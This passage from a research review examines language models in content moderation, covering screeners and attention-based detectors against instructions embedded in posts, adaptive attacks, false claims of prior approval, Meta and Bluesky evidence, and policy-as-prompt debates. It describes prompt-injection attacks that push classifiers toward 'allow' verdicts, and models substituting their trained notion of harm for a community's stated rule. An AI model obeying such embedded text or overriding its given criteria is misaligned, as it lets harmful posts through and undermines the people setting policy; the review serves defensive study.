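Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, combines several of these ideas to protect models that draft consensus statements from citizens' opinions: detecting injections, converting the opinions into a structured form and training the model by reinforcement learning. Gudiño-Rosero argues that reasoning makes such models harder to manipulate. Drafting a statement leaves much more room for interference than choosing a category, so any benefit could differ considerably in size for a classifier.

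A team that uses a commercial model can't do this training itself. It can only test whether the developer's training works on the team's task, preferably with embedded instructions to give a wrong category rather than an unrelated reply.

### Screening posts beforehand

A screener is a separate program that reads each post first and holds back any that seem to contain an instruction. It can miss an attack or reject a harmless post. Qin and colleagues measured both errors on film-review sentences.

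| Screener | Harmless sentences rejected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a small trained classifier | 92.2% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's detector, another trained classifier | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| A language model asked to detect injections | 0.8% | 9.0% |

PromptGuard rejected nearly every review, which would have made the sentiment classifier useless. On passages used for reading comprehension, it rejected only 4.4% of the harmless ones. ProtectAI's detector instead missed 66% of attacks in news articles that the model had to summarise, perhaps because a short instruction is harder to find in a long text. A screener's published error rates may therefore not apply to posts of a different length or style.

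If attacks are rare, even a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.2% can reject many more harmless reviews than attacks. If 100 of 100,000 reviews contain an embedded instruction, ProtectAI's detector would catch about 92 of them and reject about 1,200 harmless reviews. A team would have to check about 13 harmless reviews for each attack caught, or leave them out of its counts.

Film reviews rarely discuss instructions, so these rates are probably higher for posts that do. A teacher may tell pupils to ignore the previous worksheet, and a programmer may quote an attack to warn others about it. Rejecting the programmer's post would be the same kind of error as removing a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. In moderation, a language model asked whether a post is safe to process may also reject it for being hateful rather than for containing an instruction.

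Tests on scientific papers show that unusual but harmless text can mislead a screener. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026), a language model given advance information about the type of attack caught 75% of the attacks but also flagged 8% of clean texts. It often flagged equations, code and raw data as attacks. A screener based on text embeddings caught 95% of the attacks and flagged 2% of clean texts. An ordinary moderation service detected only 1% of the attacks, so a filter for harmful content cannot replace a screener for embedded instructions.

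It is difficult to reduce either false accusations or missed injections without increasing the other. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one language model argue that a text was an attack, another argue that it was harmless and a third decide. This system made fewer false accusations than a single model but was generally worse at detecting injections.

Screeners that look for instructions also tend to miss false claims. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* gives the example of DataSentinel, which adds its own instruction to the input and raises an alarm if the text stops a model from following it. A statement that a moderator has already approved a post contains no command, so it triggers no alarm. However, in a 2026 study by Thornton, comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

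Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter, which removed suspicious words from the text, did not reduce wrong verdicts any further than tags and a warning already had.

### Predicting which attacks will work

A screener normally rejects every post that contains an instruction, including those the model would have classified correctly anyway. Qin and colleagues built a detector to reject only the dangerous ones. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much information the model takes from each token. A model computes these weights many times in parallel, in components called attention heads. For each head, the detector adds up the weight on the team's instructions, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and on the post, $S_{\text{data}}$, just before the model starts its answer, and calculates

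$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

A value near 1 means the head draws mostly on the instructions, and a value near 0 means it draws mostly on the post. One small statistical model uses these ratios to estimate whether the post contains an instruction, and another uses them to estimate whether the language model will follow it. The detector rejects the post only if both estimates are above their thresholds.

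With the simplest layout, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of the 500 instructions embedded in the film reviews. A screener that rejects every attack would have rejected all 322 of these reviews unnecessarily, while the detector rejected about 40. The detector let through 8 of the 178 instructions that the model followed. With the two strongest layouts, it let through none that the model followed and rejected at most one review unnecessarily. It rejected no reviews without embedded instructions.

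A moderation team may not want this selectivity, since a post containing instructions to the moderator can deserve a closer look even if they have no effect. The selectivity is more useful in sentiment analysis, where discarding a review can distort the overall result.

The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the detector would work elsewhere. All six types of attack ended with the same sentence, an instruction to output nothing else, so the detector may have learned to recognise that sentence. This would also explain why a detector trained on one type recognised the other five perfectly. The detector's second part learned to predict whether the model would output an unrelated phrase, and predicting whether an attack would change the model's verdict may be harder. The detector also needs access to the model's attention weights, which rules out most commercial models.

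### Restricting the answer to fixed options

Limiting a typed decision model to fixed options prevents unrelated replies, but an instruction embedded in a post can still change the decision. The post affects how the model divides the probability between "flag" and "allow", and someone who writes a harmful post wants the answer to be "allow".

Jev was hijacked in 1.8% of 510 cases in Wu and Lim's study, but this is only weak evidence that fixed options would protect a moderation system. Each case offered three actions: finishing the user's task, using the previous tool again, or using a tool that served the attacker. The successful attacks were concentrated in one of the 30 attacker goals, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 6.3%. The study also tested choices of action, and the result may not carry over to moderation verdicts, because "allow" is a plausible verdict on almost any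 post, while a tool unrelated to the user's request is an odd choice.

The same version of Jev did far worse in *Too Fast to Doubt?* It answered 95% of the arithmetic questions correctly on clean pages, but at least one of two false claims led it to give the attacker's answer on 86% of them. The average across the four decision models was 81%. The two studies used different tasks as well as different attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to false claims alone, but it does show that the 1.8% is not a general measure of Jev's resistance. A confidence threshold was also an unreliable safeguard, because it let through many hijacked verdicts.

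Restricting GPT-4o-mini to a fixed set of answers also failed to help in the security-log tests. With tags and a warning, the model wrongly labelled 15% of the entries containing false claims of authority as benign, and restricting its answers raised this to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang describe the options as three labels in one place and as a binary choice in another. If the label "suspicious" was missing, the model may have labelled some entries "benign" that it would otherwise have labelled "suspicious". This could explain only part of the rise, because GPT-4o-mini seldom used a middle label in these tests.

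Letting the model reason before it answers may protect it better than restricting its answer does. *Too Fast to Doubt?* compared OpenAI's decision interface with an ordinary chat interface to the same model, GPT-6 Luna, on 48 tasks, each with two misleading versions. False claims succeeded 61% of the time with the decision interface, 35% with the chat interface and no reasoning, and 17% with brief reasoning. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the change of interface. With brief reasoning, the model answered all 48 clean tasks correctly but took 1.8 seconds on average to respond, compared with 0.16 for the decision interface.

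Reasoning helps with arithmetic because the model can recalculate the answer from the records. It has no comparable way to check whether a threat was a joke, so reasoning may help less in moderation.

### Fixed attacks and authors who adapt

Nearly all of these tests use a set of embedded texts that the researchers prepared in advance. If $h(a)$ is 1 when text $a$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, a test with $n$ texts measures the average

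$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(a_i)$$

This average is a good estimate of how often similar texts will succeed. But an author who adapts searches for any text with $h(a) = 1$ rather than choosing one at random from the researchers' set, and a defence holds only if that search fails. Even when the average is low, many texts that the researchers never tried could succeed. Developers may also have adjusted the defence until it stopped the texts in the set, which would make it look stronger than it is.

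In Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B followed 10% of the prepared instructions when the review had tags around it and the word "Output:" after it. When the attackers could adapt to the model and the detector, Qwen3-8B followed 90% to 100%. The detector still blocked every successful attack in three of the four adaptive tests. In the fourth, 24% of the attacks got past it, compared with 0.6% of the prepared ones. Each adaptive test had only 50 texts, so the 24% is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

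The adaptive tests did not include the two strongest layouts. With those layouts, Qwen3-8B followed none of 500 prepared instructions, which suggests a true rate below about 0.6% for instructions of the same kinds. The rate could be higher for an author who adapts the instructions to get past the defence.

Adapting does not always help attackers so much. Wu and Lim's attackers only doubled their low success rate, although they could see Jev's probabilities and revise their texts up to 24 times. They chose from a small fixed set of revisions, so a less restricted attacker might have done better.

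The attackers in Qin and colleagues' study could use the model's internal values and the detector's scores, which most people posting on a platform can't see. Those people usually learn only whether a post stays up, which makes adapting slower. But once one person finds a text that works, others can copy it, so a team has to repeat its tests with texts from recent posts as well as the original set.

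## Evidence from moderation systems in use

Meta and Reddit both use language models in moderation, and Meta says its models make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers. Outsiders can't check that claim, because Meta has not published the test posts or the verdicts. The best independent evidence comes from Bluesky, whose posts and moderation labels are public.

### What Meta and Reddit use language models for

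Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more of its rule enforcement on Facebook and Instagram to "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside contractors. People will still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta did not name the technology in the announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models.

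It is unclear how far the change has gone. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that language models took over about half of human review requests in 2025. Meta reportedly plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's own *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) suggests a more gradual change, describing the company as only beginning to deploy the advanced systems.

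According to The Decoder, Meta trains the models on its reviewers' past decisions. Jev's results with arbitrary codes showed that a model can match past decisions without following the written policy. Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to train on as it cuts the number of reviewers.

Reddit describes a narrower use, in which language models look for coordinated fake behaviour that older filters missed, according to Inc. Russia's account of the company's blog. Reddit says its users saw about 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. It has also expanded automated action against hateful and violent posts, though Inc. Russia does not attribute those decisions to language models. Neither claim shows how many legitimate posts the systems removed.

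### Claims of fewer mistakes than people

In its March announcement, Meta claims that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. More generally, it claims that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods.

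Meta has not published data to support any of these comparisons. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the 13% and 10% come from internal tests, with no explanation of what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Both figures are also relative, so if reviewers were wrong in 10 of every 100 decisions, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave about 9. A system that made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 20% more decisions would make about 4% more mistakes in total.

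Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced worldwide data on enforcement precision. The data cover enforcement as a whole, so they don't show whether language models did better than people or how many violations either missed.

Some Meta employees disputed the company's account in interviews with the Guardian, which *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises. They said that the AI systems often remove posts that break no rule and handle nuance badly, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. They gave no error rates. Both accounts could be true, since the average error rate could fall while errors increase in some languages or on some subjects.

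Particular errors are also hard to attribute to language models. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), another account of the same interviews, reports that Meta combines language models with older algorithms and that even employees find it hard to see how the system works.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025, while Arab48 attributes all 657 to Meta. The increase may be partly due to more people contacting the group, and Infobae cautions that the incidents do not prove that there were errors or that AI was responsible. Meta says most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 have a documented response.

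Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended in June 2026 that people review difficult appeals over disabled accounts. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research into the use of language models for moderation.

### Official records and appeals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each restriction they place on a user's content and to send a record of it to a public database. In a summary from early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.80 billion such records from 367 platforms in 180 days. Platforms reported 43% of the decisions, or about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

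That figure covers every kind of automation, from keyword filters to chat models, so it does not measure the use of language models specifically. Many of the records do not concern speech, since unsafe or prohibited products are among the most common grounds for moderation. The European Commission has since aligned the database's categories with those in the platforms' transparency reports, so researchers can check one against the other.

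Users filed 165 million internal appeals in two years, and platforms reversed their decision in 30% of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with about 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services. It also complains that in most disputes over suspended accounts the platform does not supply the content, so nobody outside the platform can review the decision.

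These percentages are not error rates, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong. If users appealed 5% of removals and platforms reversed 30% of those, the known mistakes would be 1.5% of all removals. The true share could be much higher, since many people never appeal. The figures also combine human and automated decisions.

The records don't include missed violations. If an instruction embedded in a post causes a model to answer "allow", the platform has no restriction to report and the post's author has no reason to appeal. The hijacks that researchers have produced in experiments could be common or rare on real platforms without affecting any of these numbers. Finding missed violations of any kind requires sampling the posts that a platform left up.

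### Bluesky's decisions compared with language models

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* does this for Bluesky. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains four sets of about 1,000 posts from 2025:

- posts drawn at random from the whole platform
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones
- posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets

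Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's label definitions. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.81), and a third researcher settled most of their disagreements. They called a post unsafe if it met the definition of any label, but Bluesky doesn't remove all such posts. For example, it allows adult content as long as it carries a label.

The models received either written rules or example decisions. The full rules consisted of short label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and about 1,200 words of detail on what each label covers. When given examples instead, the models saw the label definitions, ten posts per label that Bluesky had labeled, and ten safe posts. The table shows the results on the random posts, using the most typical examples of each label. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that 24 of the random posts were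 unsafe.

| System | Guidance | Unsafe posts caught, of 24 | Safe posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | rules | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | rules | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | examples | 22 | about 48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rules | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | rules | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | examples | 21 | about 56 | 0.42 |
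| Bluesky's service | | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

The models clearly found more unsafe posts than Bluesky did, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only 24 unsafe posts to find. Gemini's recall of 67% has a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 82%.

Bluesky's automated system looks only at images and applies fixed thresholds to the scores of a commercial classifier. Human moderators assign the labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The experiment therefore compares models that read every post with a service that has no automated check for hostile text. Much of the gap may come from posts that no moderator saw, so it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than Bluesky's moderators.

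Checking every post with a language model also produces false positives. Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the safe random posts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 15 million safe posts among the 1.14 billion that the researchers collected over ten months. Bluesky's service issued 11.9 million labels in total in that time. A platform would probably need people to check the flags, or would have to accept lower recall.

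The annotators judged 35% of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones to be unsafe, and Gemini caught 87% of these with a precision of 80%. Bluesky scored zero only because the researchers had selected posts it had not labelled. On the posts it had labelled, Bluesky's F1 was 0.91 and the models' was 0.92. The annotators judged about 16% of those labels unnecessary, and the published scores imply that the models also flagged between two thirds and three quarters of the posts with unnecessary labels. The models and Bluesky may therefore share a tendency to label too much.

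No model in the table flagged a post from the verified organisations when given the full rules. These posts are easy to classify, however, so the false positives on random posts are a better guide to performance in ordinary use.

### Rules, examples and guard models

Gemini and GPT-5.6 Terra each had nearly the same F1 with rules as with examples, but with examples GPT caught seven more unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 25 more safe ones. Most of the open models did worse with examples.

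Adding detailed rules to the short definitions helped every model. It roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers had Claude Sonnet write most of these rules from the image classifier's documentation. The rules did not come from Bluesky's instructions to its moderators, which are not public.

The choice of examples strongly affected the false-positive rate on random posts. Averaged over ten models, the rate was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with the examples most similar to the post. This seems to contradict Mazzoni and Failla's finding that similar past decisions improved Jev's verdicts on posts from the same benchmark, but a difference in design may explain it. Mazzoni and Failla chose similar cases whatever their verdicts, so a harmless post would often be accompanied by similar harmless posts.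 In the Bluesky study, every request contained examples of violations, whether or not the post resembled one, and the safe examples came from organisations that rarely swear. A crude but harmless post would then look most like the examples labelled "rude", and that label accounted for 43% of all false positives in the example tests.

Examples also cost more than rules, particularly because many of them contained images. Labelling the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $63 with the full rules and $2,001 with typical examples. Gemma 4, running on a single graphics card, handled about 49 posts with text and an image per minute with rules and about 10 with examples. With rules, around 53 such cards could keep up with Bluesky's average volume if every post had text and an image. Fewer would be enough in practice because posts without images take less time.

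Guard models did poorly. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its built-in policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a small guard model whose developers trained it to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts. This was partly because the researchers asked it a separate question about each of ten labels and counted a post as flagged if any answer passed the threshold. An independent 4% chance of a false positive on each question would be enough to flag about 34% of posts. A higher threshold might have helped.

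The study gives no accuracy for posts without images. Its closest test of text is the three labels that Bluesky leaves to people, which also caused most of the disagreements between the annotators. Chou and colleagues' comparison with Bluesky's moderators is a more direct test of text alone, but it left out the harder cases. *Lost in Moderation*, an outside audit of commercial moderation services, found that they flag some harmless texts about social groups and miss some hate speech against them.

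### Who controls a policy written as a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a community that puts its rules in a prompt gives up some control over what those rules mean. Better accuracy would not solve this problem.

Their technical argument starts from the instruction hierarchy, in which the model's developer comes first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. A community's rules rank somewhere below the developer's instructions, so the model should apply them only where they are compatible with the instructions ranked above them. A community that writes a rule is only adding one instruction to a set that it doesn't control and usually can't see, though it may think the rule is binding.

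The paper reports no experiment, but the Bluesky study contains an example of a provider's rules taking precedence. Google's filter blocked some requests before Gemini could answer. When the requests contained examples, it blocked 11.4% of the posts in the labelled set. No change to Bluesky's policy could have prevented this. A platform can avoid such filters by running an open model itself. The researchers did this and had no refusals.

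For most rules, though, the ranking is probably not the main difficulty. A ban on film spoilers, for example, is unlikely to conflict with anything a provider has written. The experiments with changing criteria suggest another problem. Models apply the idea of harm they learned in training instead of the stated criterion, and this could happen even if the community's rule ranked first.

Neumann and colleagues also argue that volunteer moderators lose practice if a model applies the rules. Moderators learn how a rule works by applying it and arguing over difficult cases, and they use that knowledge to revise the rule. If they use a model, they may start wording rules to suit it, and some may keep the prompt secret for fear that users will find ways around it. A model also can't be held accountable for its decisions, so Neumann and colleagues think it should only assist human moderators.

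Willner (2026) argues the opposite in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. He says that because a written policy can change without retraining the model, enforcement no longer has to lag behind the rules, and the people who write the rules control enforcement themselves. Willner has a commercial interest in this view as co-founder of Zentropi, the company behind CoPE.

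His example is a classifier that detects requests to undress real people in photographs, which he says he built in about an hour. He reports that it works well on real examples from X but gives no error rate. He had not tested it on a second dataset, where he expects its accuracy to be somewhat lower. The hour was therefore enough to write the policy but not to find out whether the model follows it. Neumann and colleagues likewise say that any new prompt needs evaluation and trials before anyone relies on it.

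The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Willner accepts that leading general models tend to follow their own safety training, and says Zentropi trained CoPE to avoid this. He also limits his claim to categories on which people can reasonably agree, and calls evaluation "genuinely difficult".

Another advantage of a written policy is that anyone can read it if the platform publishes it, but readers may still be unable to predict the verdicts. Given the same full policy, Gemma 4 labelled a post in favour of punching Nazis a threat, while Qwen 3.5 treated it as a political opinion and allowed it. Each cited a passage of the policy in support. When two of the researchers reviewed posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, they agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. A community could settle such cases by editing the policy, as Willner proposes, but its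 members would first have to find the disagreements and decide what they want the rule to mean.
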